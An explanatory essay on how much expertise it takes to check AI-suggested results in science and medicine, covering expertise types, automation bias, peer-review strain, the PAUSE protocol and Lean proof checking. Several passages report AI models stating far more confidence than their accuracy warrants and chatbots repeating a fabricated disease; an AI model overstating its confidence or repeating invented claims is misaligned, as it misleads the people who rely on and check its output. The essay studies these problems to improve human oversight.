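# How Much Expertise It Takes to Check AI-Suggested Results in Science and Medicine

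## What a check on an AI result involves

An AI-suggested result is a hypothesis, data analysis, mathematical proof, discovery claim or clinical recommendation that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has produced and that a person must decide whether to rely on. That person may be a journal referee, a doctor seeing a patient, a laboratory head choosing which experiment to fund, or an official judging whether someone else's check was good enough. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, now produce many of these results and present them as finished prose, often faster than specialists can read it.

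A checker has three questions to answer. Is the claim correct? Is it the claim we wanted? What follows from it?

Suppose an AI system goes through a hospital's patient records and reports that a certain drug lowers C-reactive protein, a substance in the blood that rises with inflammation. Checking this is mostly a matter of data and statistics, such as whether the patients on the drug resembled the others to begin with and whether the program treated a missing blood test as a zero. A good statistician could settle much of this without knowing any pharmacology. But if the hospital wanted to know whether the drug prevents heart attacks, someone also has to know what C-reactive protein does and does not predict, because a drug may lower it without preventing heart attacks. Even if the drug does prevent them, whether to prescribe it depends on side effects, price, what else the patient takes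 and what the patient wants.

The first two questions can have different answers even where correctness is about as certain as it gets. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave an OpenAI model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies curved shapes through differential equations. The model answered eleven of the 92 problems that were still open when the test began. Two of those answers were correct for the questions as the team had written them down but did not solve the problems that mathematicians had meant to pose. In one, the wording let a parameter equal zero, in which case the equation imposed no real condition. In the other, the wording left out a technical condition of the original. Lean, a proof assistant (software that checks each step of a proof written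 in a formal language), had correctly accepted both answers, and more proof checking would not have exposed the faults in the questions.

Part of the third question is not technical. In *Expertise revisited II*, the sociologists Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) divide decisions about technology into a technical phase, where people earn a say through relevant expertise or experience, and a political phase, where people have a say because the outcome affects them. A cardiologist can tell a patient how often the drug causes nausea, but the patient decides how much nausea is worth putting up with.

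### Kinds of expertise

Collins and Evans have studied expertise for decades, and their scheme fits the position of someone checking an AI result well. Its core is contributory expertise, which a 2008 *American Scientist* review of their book *Rethinking Expertise* describes as enough skill and tacit knowledge (know-how that people cannot completely write down) to take part fully in an activity. Someone who runs gravitational-wave experiments, for example, has contributory expertise in gravitational-wave physics. A "domain expert", a person trained and practised in the field to which a result belongs, has much the same kind of expertise.

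The less obvious kind is interactional expertise, the ability to discuss a field competently without being able to do its work. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, trace the term to Collins's fieldwork. From the mid-1990s he spent years among gravitational-wave physicists, and towards the end of that decade he was talking technical physics with them, although he was not a physicist. In 2000 he had a heated dispute with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, the American project to detect gravitational waves. Collins, borrowing his case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, argued that Barish did not yet know enough about noise in the 40-metre prototype to build the 4-kilometre machines with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype had already reached the required sensitivity to displacement, and that doing the same over a longer baseline was engineering. Collins could follow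 that reply and argue back, although he could not have built the detector.

How far can talk alone take a person? Collins and Evans conjecture that an interactional expert could, in principle, become indistinguishable from a practitioner in any test that uses only language. They did not really believe it at first. They went looking for the point of failure by testing whether blind people could pass as sighted in conversation, and to their surprise did not find it. They still call the idea a conjecture, and a hard one to prove or refute. Two qualifications matter for anyone who hopes to check results in a field not their own. This expertise comes from long immersion among people who do the work, and Collins and Evans suspect that it decays or distorts without continued contact with them; an afternoon's reading is a different thing. And Collins and colleagues think that in many circumstances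 a purely interactional expert should not hold the power that goes with a professional scientist's responsibility. Still, they note that peer reviewers are usually thought of as mainly interactional experts, so a good deal of ordinary scientific checking already rests on people who could not have produced the work in front of them. (Where exactly one kind of expertise ends and the other begins, they admit, they have not resolved.)

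A check also requires knowing whom to ask, and mistakes about this are harder to notice. After the Chernobyl accident, government scientists had to advise on sheep grazing radioactive pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. As Collins and colleagues retell the case, the scientists thought the problem was about radioactive half-lives and how the isotopes interacted with soil and vegetation. They therefore saw no need to consult the farmers, who knew how sheep are kept on those hills, and their advice left out something that mattered. Collins and colleagues consider choosing the relevant expertise a technical judgment in its own right, and they concede that neither politicians nor certified experts reliably get it right. In the hospital example, the statistician and the cardiologist might both approve the report without asking the laboratory technician who would have remembered that the hospital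 changed its blood test halfway through the records.

Checking an AI result also requires knowledge of AI. In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, Noble (2026) argues that scientists who use AI models must understand how people design, build and test them, though they need not be able to program one from scratch. She argues that they must also be able to challenge the models' output, which still requires knowledge of the scientific field. She doubts that one person needs all these skills and expects teams to supply them.

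### What a check establishes, and what weakens it

Verification means establishing that a result is correct, by proof checking, replication, experiment or trial. Even when done well, it has limits. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, point out that replication shows a result to be robust, and that a formal proof shows only that the formalized statement follows, given a trustworthy checker. Understanding is separate from verification. People understand a result when they can explain why it holds, defend it and contest it, and Heidari and Mohseni also require that a community keep the skills to do this without depending on a particular AI system. In their terms, a claim whose correctness people have checked by accepted methods is a verified finding, and it becomes an understood finding when people also understand it in this sense. A mathematician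 may confirm every line of a machine's proof and learn that the theorem is true without learning why, though people dispute whether that is a reason not to use the result.

Human oversight means that a person can examine, correct or reject an AI output before or while it takes effect. Two habits undermine it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong. The standard definition, by Mosier and colleagues and quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, covers two errors: missing a problem because the machine did not flag it (omission), and following bad advice because the machine gave it (commission). Automation complacency is checking a machine less than its error rate warrants, usually because it has mostly been right. A doctor who prescribes a drug the software recommends, despite clear evidence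 against it in the patient's chart, shows automation bias. An analyst who stops opening the program's code after twenty clean reports has become complacent, even if the twenty-first report contains no mistake. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found both habits in experts as well as novices. It also found that simple practice does not cure complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

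Two more terms concern the checker's skill over time. Deskilling is losing a skill by letting a machine do the work. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because a machine did the work during training. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing the two terms together. The two problems call for different remedies because a trainee who never learned a skill, unlike a surgeon who has gone rusty, has nothing to refresh.

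### Why good prose and a stated confidence prove little

Readers have long taken polished writing as a sign of careful work, with some reason. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review, from January 2018 to June 2024. Among recent papers written without a language model, those in more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Among papers that showed signs of a language model's help, those in more complex prose were less likely to be published. Referees' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same pattern. The researchers inferred AI use from word patterns in abstracts, an imperfect method, and could not establish cause. The models involved are now old, but the likely reason for the reversal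 is that polished prose no longer takes an author much effort, and that still applies to newer models, which write better.

Fabricated material can spread widely if it seems plausible. Sharp's *In the age of AI, we must double down on the skills* recounts how a team led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg invented a disease called "bixonimania" in 2024 and described it in blog posts and two preprints. The text included thanks to a colleague at Starfleet Academy and a statement that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots still repeated information about the disease, and a peer-reviewed article cited one of the preprints, which led the journal to retract the article. A reader without medical training could have caught the fabrication by opening the source.

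According to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*, clinicians put less effort into finding another interpretation when an AI's recommendation is coherent, which makes them more likely to accept it uncritically. Noble adds that researchers more readily accept a wrong conclusion from an opaque model when it matches their existing hypothesis.

A system's stated confidence can mislead a checker. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) explains that when a model is asked how sure it is, the reply is more generated text. The model has learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they are right. Measurements mostly support this, though the results vary by model. In the audit *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly all its answers a confidence of 90 or more out of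 100. Its stated confidence averaged about 98, but it was right about 82% of the time. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated under the audit's easier condition, meaning that its stated confidence roughly matched how often it was right, and mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried. A model's general reputation is not much help either. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 models on 200 questions, found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated.

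On hard research problems, a model's stated confidence can far exceed its success rate. The model that Khaitan and colleagues tested gave itself an average 62% chance of solving each of the 87 conjectures that remained after their audit. That implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine. It made these forecasts before attempting the conjectures, which it had itself picked as promising, so they do not show how far to trust its confidence in a finished proof. The forecasts were still somewhat informative, since the model solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher and five of the remaining 70. A checker could reasonably use such numbers to decide what to look at first, but using them to decide what to believe is riskier. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that people may overtrust a precise figure even when a model is well calibrated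 on average.

### When the machine is the better judge

None of this makes the human expert the safer judge by default. Solving nine of 87 problems was a poor result compared with the forecast, but remarkable by the standards of the recent past, because these were open research problems and the attempt took about three weeks. Heidari and Mohseni report that in October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new results in mathematics and theoretical computer science from an internal model, many with proofs that a proof assistant can check. In medicine, *From de-skilling to up-skilling*, an opinion piece, points to a growing number of publications in which AI models, or clinicians working with them, outperform clinicians alone. People are not clearly better at knowing their own limits either, since two of the models in *ConfidenceBench* scored better than its human tester. A checker can therefore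 err by accepting wrong machine outputs (overreliance) or by rejecting right ones (underreliance). A doctor can harm a patient by overruling a correct diagnosis as well as by accepting a wrong one.

Bainbridge (1983) described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation*, using examples from chemical plants and similar industries, and some from aircraft cockpits. Companies installed automatic control because it did the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to monitor whether it was working. If the computer makes the decisions because human judgment is inadequate, she asked, which of its decisions should the human accept? She called the monitor's task impossible. Her conclusion applies only partly to science, because her operators had to judge in real time, whereas a referee can take weeks and ask for a replication. It applies more closely to a doctor in an emergency, who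 also has to decide quickly.

Bainbridge's argument about skill carries over more directly. A designer who automates everything that can be automated leaves people with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate, and removes the routine work that kept them in practice. Physical skills deteriorate without use, and so does the knowledge needed to diagnose a fault, which people build up by acting and seeing what happens. An experienced operator who has spent years watching a screen may have lost these skills, but will have to take over when something unusual goes wrong and the job demands more skill than average. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have. She wrote that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest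 investment in training people.

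## Deciding how much expertise a result calls for

Most people who receive an AI-suggested result can't check all of it, so they have to decide early how closely to look and whom to ask. Most of that decision depends on five questions, which they can usually answer before reading the result in detail.

1. What kind of claim is it?
2. Is there a test outside the AI system, and what does it cost?
3. How much harm would an error do, and could anyone undo it?
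4. How many later claims will rest on it?
5. How far does it lie from the reviewer's own field?

A single AI answer often contains several kinds of claim, which can take different amounts of expertise to check. The hospital report described earlier might state that patients on the drug had lower C-reactive protein, conclude that the drug caused this, and suggest prescribing it more widely. Recounting the records would settle the first claim. The causal claim needs a comparison of similar patients, and the advice needs evidence about heart attacks and side effects. The length of an answer is a poor guide to how much work it takes to check. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026), in *Managing Verification Debt*, point out that a short reply may introduce an assumption that takes days to investigate, while a long summary of familiar material may be easy to assess.

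An outside test is one whose outcome does not depend on the AI's own account, such as an experiment, a check against new data or a proof assistant. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment*, Buck, Caesar and colleagues (2026) separate "verification-rich" problems from "verification-poor" ones. If an AI system proposes faster code, anyone can run the code and time it. If it concludes that the Atlantic's main system of currents is close to collapse, nobody can run an experiment to find out, and the best available answer is what specialists conclude from conflicting observations and models. Checking such a result depends mostly on expert judgment, which takes time. In the study, 13 climate scientists turned an AI draft about those currents into a report of about 8,000 words that drew on 79 papers. They kept most of the AI's draft but contributed 58% of the final content. Between them they logged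 about 46 and a half hours, more than one person's working week, and they guessed that such a job would normally take 100 to 200 hours. These figures may be favourable to the AI, because the scientists were also co-authors of the study, which had no comparison group.

The same result can need very different checks depending on what people will do with it. If the hospital wants its report only to plan a small follow-up study, an afternoon's check by a statistician may be enough, because the follow-up will probably expose a mistake before much money is spent. If doctors will change prescriptions because of the report, a mistake could lead to heart attacks, so the hospital needs a cardiologist and evidence from trials.

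An error also does more harm when other work depends on it. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*, recall the claim that biologists had found arsenic-based life, which failed replication and wasted years of the field's resources. No AI was involved, but the same applies to AI-suggested results. A result that is the starting assumption for five projects deserves a better check than the same result in a footnote.

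Distance from one's own field is probably the hardest of these things to judge honestly. Celik and Al-Hashimi note that an expert may assess in minutes a claim that takes a novice days, and that a researcher from another field may be unable to assess it at all. They would assign such a claim to a suitable reviewer and delay anything that depends on it until the review is finished. But people outside their field are also worse at noticing that a claim contains an assumption worth checking, as happened to the scientists who advised on the Cumbrian sheep. A reviewer who is unsure whether a result falls within her field should treat it as outside her field.

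A competent non-specialist can check a result alone if an outside test takes little time or money, the decision is reversible and nothing else depends on the result. If there is no outside test and the decision is irreversible, it makes sense to ask at least two domain experts before anyone acts, preferably experts who do not share the same assumptions. Most results fall somewhere in between, and when these factors call for different levels of expertise, the choice should usually depend on the likely harm.

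The table gives the easiest reliable check for each type of result, and the expertise a reviewer still needs after the result passes.

| Type of result | Cheapest sound check | Expertise still needed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Run it through a proof assistant if a formal version exists; otherwise a specialist reads every step | A mathematician from the area, to judge whether the formal statement and its definitions match the intended problem |
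| Hypothesis | Search the literature for evidence against it, then run the least expensive experiment that could prove it wrong | Someone who works in the field, to judge whether a rival explanation predicts the same outcome |
| Data analysis | Rerun the code from the raw data, and try it on data with a known answer | A statistician for the design, and someone who knows how the data came about |
| Discovery claim | Have a separate team repeat the finding with new data or samples | Specialists in the measurement, to rule out faults of method, and in the field, to say whether the finding is new |
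| Clinical recommendation | Compare it with the patient's chart and with current guidelines or trial results | A clinician who can examine the patient and tell whether the evidence applies to someone like them |

Proofs are the only results that something like a proof assistant can check. Cornelio and colleagues explain that this kind of checking doesn't work for the natural sciences in general, because they have no agreed set of axioms from which software could derive everything else (quantum mechanics and gravity, for instance, are not consistent with each other). All the other checks need some evidence from the real world, and they can take anything from an hour of computing to a trial that lasts years.

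*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a model from search theory to work out when a checker should stop. A sensible checker continues until the chance of a remaining error is so low that another minute of looking isn't worthwhile. That threshold depends on how much harm an error would do and how quickly the checker finds errors, but not on how good the AI is. A better AI lets the checker reach the threshold sooner, but errors slip through at the same rate, at least until the AI is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile.

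The model also quantifies the loss from overreliance. Suppose a checker underestimates the AI's error rate by a factor of m, and needs κ minutes on average to find an error that is there. The net loss per task, with the harm from missed errors converted into time, is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. If κ is ten minutes and the AI errs three times as often as the checker thinks, the checker stops about 11 minutes early, but the additional missed errors do harm equivalent to 20 minutes, for a net loss of nine. Timing the work would show only the 11 minutes saved. The paper's experiment supports this pattern, but its checker was an AI system, so it is weak evidence about people.

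### The PAUSE protocol

A busy researcher also needs a fixed point at which to stop and ask such questions. Celik and Al-Hashimi propose one in *The Socratic PAUSE* (November 2026). They worry that a suggestion can come to be treated as fact during a long exchange with a chatbot. A researcher offers a tentative premise, the AI elaborates on it, and the researcher includes the elaboration in the next prompt as if it were established. After enough rounds, the researcher may be unable to tell which statements came from a published paper and which came from the AI.

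Their remedy is to treat an AI contribution as provisional until a researcher has examined it at a "decision gate". The four gates come when researchers pick one hypothesis out of a brainstorm, try out a method, start to present a result as a claim, and use that claim in a thesis, paper or proposal. Between gates they may explore freely. An unchecked assumption that supports several conclusions calls for a pause at any stage, as does a contribution that goes beyond the researcher's expertise. How thorough the pause needs to be depends on the stakes, how well the researcher knows the field and how easily she could undo the decision.

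At each gate the researcher takes five steps, whose initials spell PAUSE. Celik and Al-Hashimi illustrate them with a team that has used AI to design a controller, the software that keeps a robot on a set path. In simulation the robot strays less from its path than before, and the team wants to move on to real hardware.

*Pin down the claim* means stating exactly what the decision is about, in one's own words. At first, the team claims only that "tracking error falls in simulation". The pinned-down claim also includes the operating conditions under which this should hold and a safety requirement that a low average error is not enough to meet.

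*Ask and challenge* means looking for an objection that could change the decision. The team asks what a controls expert would criticize, which leads it to examine how the simulation ran and the older controller used as the baseline.

*Uncover assumptions and alternatives* means working out what must be true for the claim to hold, and whether something else would explain the same facts. Here the team discovers that nobody had compared the simulated sensor noise with measurements from the real sensors. It also finds that nobody had tuned the baseline as carefully as the new controller, so part of the improvement may come from an unfair comparison.

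To *scrutinise the evidence*, the researcher matches the check to the claim. For a statement about the literature, she finds the source and reads the relevant passage; for code, she writes tests based on the research design; for a mathematical argument, she verifies each step that matters. An AI's criticism of its own output may help her find errors, but Celik and Al-Hashimi do not accept it as a substitute for a source, a test or an observation. The robot team checks the noise model against the sensors, reruns the simulations and schedules hardware tests, but it still lacks a fair comparison with a properly tuned baseline.

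*Exercise judgment* ends the pause with one of four outcomes. The researcher may accept the contribution for a stated use, revise it and examine it again, reject it and write down why so that no one unknowingly reintroduces it, or defer it and specify what evidence is missing. The team defers. It no longer treats the simulation as evidence that the controller is ready for use, though it has not shown that the controller is bad. A record of the decision, which can be kept in a notebook, lists the claim, its intended use, the checks, any unresolved questions and the reason for the outcome, with a name and a date if the decision is consequential.

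PAUSE is a proposal that has not been tested in a trial. Celik and Al-Hashimi cite indirect support, such as classroom studies in which pupils gave more considered answers after a silence, and experiments in which making people think before they accepted an AI's recommendation reduced overreliance. They suggest a controlled study that would compare PAUSE with unrestricted AI use, a generic checklist and a plain delay of the same length, on tasks that contain planted flaws. The plain delay matters because if waiting works equally well, the five steps add nothing. They also concede that the steps can become a formality.

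Someone far from her own field can complete all five steps of PAUSE in good faith and never think of an objection that a specialist would raise at once. Under the protocol, she should consult someone when a contribution goes beyond her expertise, but she has to notice that it does. PAUSE seems most useful for making people use the expertise they have and for leaving a record that a colleague with more expertise can question.

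### What a stricter reviewer gains

The value of careful review depends heavily on what share of the results being reviewed are wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI system produces 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a reviewer passes 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. She passes 40 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so only about 30% of what she passes is true. A laboratory that tested everything she passed would spend most of its budget on false hypotheses.

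Now suppose she learns to recognise every true hypothesis but still passes 10% of the false ones. The share of true hypotheses among those she passes rises only to 34%. If instead she still passes 80% of the true ones but only 3% of the false ones, the share rises to 58%. Because false hypotheses outnumber true ones by 19 to one here, small changes in the percentage of false ones she passes have large effects. So when a laboratory hires a better reviewer for such a pile, most of the benefit comes from rejecting false hypotheses more reliably.

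Stricter reviewers usually reject more true hypotheses too. If the stricter reviewer passed only 60% of the true hypotheses, about half of what she passed would be true, but she would have rejected 20 of the 50 true ones instead of ten. Whether that is better overall depends on how bad a missed discovery is compared with a wasted experiment.

Adding a second reviewer can work better than relying on a single strict one. Suppose the first reviewer passes 135 hypotheses, and a colleague who passes 80% of true hypotheses and 10% of false ones examines only those. About 32 true and nine or ten false hypotheses remain, so 77% of them are true. This works only if the two reviewers make their mistakes independently. A colleague who is persuaded by the same false hypotheses adds little, and two copies of one AI model are likely to share mistakes in this way. The calculation doesn't establish whether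 scientists who rate untested hypotheses come close to these rates.

If 500 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, the same reviewer, with her original error rates, would accept a set that was 89% true. A reviewer's past record is therefore a poor guide to how many of the results she accepts from a new AI system will be true, unless the share of true results is similar.

### When results arrive faster than people can check them

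If the reviewer in this example spent an hour on each hypothesis, she would need 25 forty-hour weeks to check what the AI system might produce in an afternoon. Cornelio and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck, because AI can generate many hypotheses quickly but slow manual evaluation by domain experts limits how many become discoveries. Cory-Wright, in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery*, adds that laboratory experiments, clinical trials and peer review cannot easily grow at the same rate as AI-generated ideas. AI systems can also produce whole papers. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, cite one system that wrote papers for about $15 each and another that produced 100 papers in 228 hours, though they find that such systems do not yet consistently meet the standards of major conferences and journals.

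*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) measures the imbalance as "verification pressure", which is the number of claims that arrive in a given period, multiplied by the time needed to check each one and divided by the checking time available in that period. If a journal receives 100 claims a week, each takes six hours to check, and its reviewers have 300 hours a week, the pressure is 2. Above 1, reviewers cannot check everything. The chance that any given claim is checked is then one divided by the pressure, or a half in this example, assuming that claims are chosen at random, which they need not be.

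Celik and Al-Hashimi use the term verification debt for outstanding checks on results that people have already begun to rely on. Delay alone creates no debt, so the hospital can file its unchecked report away without taking on any. It takes on debt if it designs next year's study around the report, and each further study that builds on the first makes an error more damaging and its origin harder to trace. Celik and Al-Hashimi do not expect anyone to complete every check, since science would stop if every proposition needed proof beyond doubt. A responsible person may knowingly accept some debt at a decision gate.

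Celik and Al-Hashimi's main example comes from mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts on 372 families of problems, while mathematicians were still working through the company's claimed solution of the Navier–Stokes problem from a month earlier. A claimed proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis has since followed. The manuscripts had reached different stages of verification, and some later needed revision or withdrawal. This is a very large backlog, but by Celik and Al-Hashimi's own definition it becomes debt only as other people build on the results.

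The best figures on checking capacity come from journals, and they cover all research, not just AI-suggested results. Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, reports that submissions rose in 2025 by about 20% at the publisher Elsevier and by more than 30% at Springer Nature. Submissions through ScholarOne, a system many journals use, rose by only 7% that year, but Delquié (2026), in *The Pressure Point*, reports that they were 33% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than in the same quarter of 2025. Editors using the system now reject 2.49 manuscripts without review for every one they accept, up from 1.69 in 2022. Submission counts overstate the amount of new research, because a paper sent to three journals in turn counts three times, but each journal still has to deal with it.

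Reviewers have become harder to find. According to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026), reviewers accepted 43% of ScholarOne invitations in 2018 but only 22% in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over roughly the same period, so the number accepted may have stayed about level. Morley, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Decreasing Reviewer Engagement Trends at Two STFM Journals*, found that the share of invited reviewers who agreed to review for the journal *Family Medicine* fell from 71% in 2010 to 42% in 2025. Those who agreed also became less likely to finish. For every 100 invitations, Silverchair, which runs ScholarOne, counts a combined 407 days of waiting for people who decline or never reply.

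AI did not start this decline. In six ecology and evolution journals that Achim cites, the share of invitations that led to a completed review had already fallen from about 56% in 2003 to 37% in 2015. The report that NISO summarises concludes that peer review is under strain but, by most measures, still working. Reviewing capacity can also grow quickly. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that AAAI, a large AI conference, received nearly 29,000 papers for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, and tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people. But a committee that triples in a year has probably gained more newcomers than experienced reviewers, and its size doesn't show how many members could spot a subtle mistake.

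Some journals receive more papers than they can review. In December 2026, Turner published *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers*, which includes a journal's letter rejecting his team's paper before any referee had read it. The journal said its reviewing capacity had not kept pace with a dramatic increase in submissions.

Checking also takes up some of the time that AI saves. Achim cites a survey in which 46% of the scientists who said AI saved them time spent more than a quarter of the saved time checking its outputs. He also offers an economic model of how the shortage might make itself worse. Editors have relied on a paper's ambition as a sign of its author's quality, because weaker researchers found ambitious work hard to imitate. AI makes it easier to imitate, so editors spend more of the scarce reviewing time on weaker papers. Reviewers in the model volunteer because they expect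 to contribute to science, so they then volunteer less. Beyond some point, the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall, even if editors choose the best possible rules. This is a theoretical result, not a forecast, and it doesn't hold if editors can observe quality directly. In the model, better information at the first screening helps, and so does anything that reduces the reviewer time a check requires.

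When a laboratory or hospital has too few experts to check every result, the practical response is to choose which ones they check rather than leave it to chance or order of arrival. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) would direct scarce human checking to work that is uncertain, consequential and neglected. To do this in their own projects, people need to know which claims depend on which. Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest a map that links each claim to its sources, assumptions and tests, and names whoever checked it. If an assumption fails, the team can trace every conclusion that used it. The map can also reveal claims that support only one another, which may look like strong agreement but have no independent evidence. An idea that supports no other claims yet can stay unchecked, as long as everyone can see that it is unchecked.

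## Checking a machine-generated proof

Since at least 1976, mathematicians have had to decide whether to trust proofs that nobody can check by hand. That year Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no neighbouring regions share a colour. They reduced the infinitely many possible maps to nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions, which a computer then checked. Referees could follow the reduction but couldn't repeat the computer's work, and some mathematicians were reluctant to call the result a proof. Most of the remaining doubt went away in 2005, when Georges Gonthier had a proof assistant check the whole argument, including the computer's part. MadMode's *Formal Verification is catching up with cutting-edge Mathematics* cites the 29-year gap as a sign of how far machine checking used to lag behind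 new mathematics.

The Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, had a similar history. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es*, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson presented a proof in 1998, and after four years a panel of twelve referees said it was only 99% sure the proof was correct. Hales then worked from 2003 to 2014 to have a machine check it.

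In both cases, people devised the argument and could explain its outline years before a proof assistant confirmed it. AI may now produce a machine-checked proof before anyone can explain it, and the person deciding whether to rely on it may be unable to follow any of the mathematics.

### How a proof assistant works

Most recent AI-generated formal proofs use Lean. A user begins with a formal statement, such as "the sum of two even integers is even", in a language where every term has an exact definition ("even" means twice some integer). The user then writes a proof script. In this example, the script might state that if the two numbers are twice m and twice n, their sum is twice (m + n), and leave the algebra to a standard routine. A large program expands the script into a complete derivation, and a much smaller program, the kernel, checks every step against fixed rules of logic.

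*Lean*, a set of MIT lecture notes (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), describes a proof assistant's small trusted kernel, which checks untrusted proofs. The kernel applies the same checks to a script from an AI system as to one from a famous mathematician, and it rejects any step that doesn't follow. This is why proof assistants suit language models, which produce many plausible steps and some wrong ones.

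Every proof starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Lean has three standard ones, which are roughly that two propositions are equal if each implies the other, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that equivalent objects become equal once they are grouped by that equivalence. Few mathematicians would object to any of these. But a user can add other axioms, including false ones, or type `sorry` where a proof is missing. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, recommends a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals both added axioms and uses of `sorry`.

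The kernel is software and can have bugs. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar, a specialist in formal verification, posted an AI-assisted Lean proof that the Collatz conjecture is false. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. The proof established that some number fails, but did not identify one. According to IT之家's *AI 辅助“推翻”考拉兹猜想失败，Lean 4.32.2 修复内核漏洞* (2026), Kumar then discovered that the same method could make Lean accept a plainly false statement. Another researcher, Kiran Gopinathan, reduced the problem to a short example and reported it on 28 July. The kernel had been skipping a check on certain nested definitions. Lean's developers wrote a fix about an hour after the report and released it the same day.

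The main protection against such bugs is to run the proof through several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. If two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one kernel is unlikely to appear in another. In a presentation from June, Lean (2026) lists kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself, along with a public site where anyone can submit a new one.

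### What the checker still has to judge

None of these programs can tell whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. The following line is a complete and valid Lean proof:

```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, 1 / x = 0 := ⟨0, by simp⟩
```

Lean accepts a proof that some real number x has 1/x = 0, which uses x = 0 as the example. In ordinary mathematics the statement is false, because 1/x is never 0 and 1/0 is undefined. But Lean requires division to return something for every input, so Mathlib, its main mathematical library, defines 1/0 as 0. This is convenient, and harmless to people who know about it. If the statement also required x to be nonzero, it would be false in Lean too.

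If the same slip occurred in a two-page statement about curved spaces, a mathematician who had never used Lean might not know that the condition was needed, and a programmer who knew Lean well might not see that leaving it out made the theorem trivial. Checking a formal statement takes both kinds of knowledge, which different members of a team can supply. The two conjectures that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra answered as written, but not as intended, had faults of this sort.

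The Lean community's guide also warns of cruder problems. Someone can write a complicated statement, name it `TheRiemannHypothesis` and prove it, even if it has nothing to do with the Riemann hypothesis. Someone could also redefine the whole numbers and prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

1. Read the formal statement and the definitions it depends on, compare them with the problem as mathematicians pose it, and try extreme cases such as zero or an empty set. If the statement is not already in Mathlib, this needs a Lean expert as well as a specialist in the field.
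2. Compile the author's files from scratch, list the axioms, and make sure that the project uses the official library rather than an altered copy.
3. Run the finished proof through separate kernels, and compare what it proves with a copy of the statement that the author did not supply.

The second and third steps mostly need computing skill. The first needs mathematical judgment but may involve very little reading. In *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers*, Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov (2026) had AI agents write Lean proofs for four toy scientific problems, such as how long a cup of coffee takes to cool. The proofs were 115 to 428 lines long, and a person had to read only the 16 to 97 lines that contained the assumptions and conclusions. The share that someone has to read can be far smaller in a proof of a famous conjecture.

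### The Riemann hypothesis

The zeta function is a function of complex numbers that encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the function equals zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays about as close as possible to its expected value. Many later theorems depend on the hypothesis being true.

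Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, notes that new claimed proofs of the hypothesis appear every year and almost all are wrong. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at the AI company Anthropic, posted a four-page note announcing that he had found a proof with Claude, the company's AI model. He released the proof as Lean code, without an accompanying paper. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) puts the code at 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. By his own account, the work began in earnest only on 6 October, and the decisive combination of methods came on 15 November.

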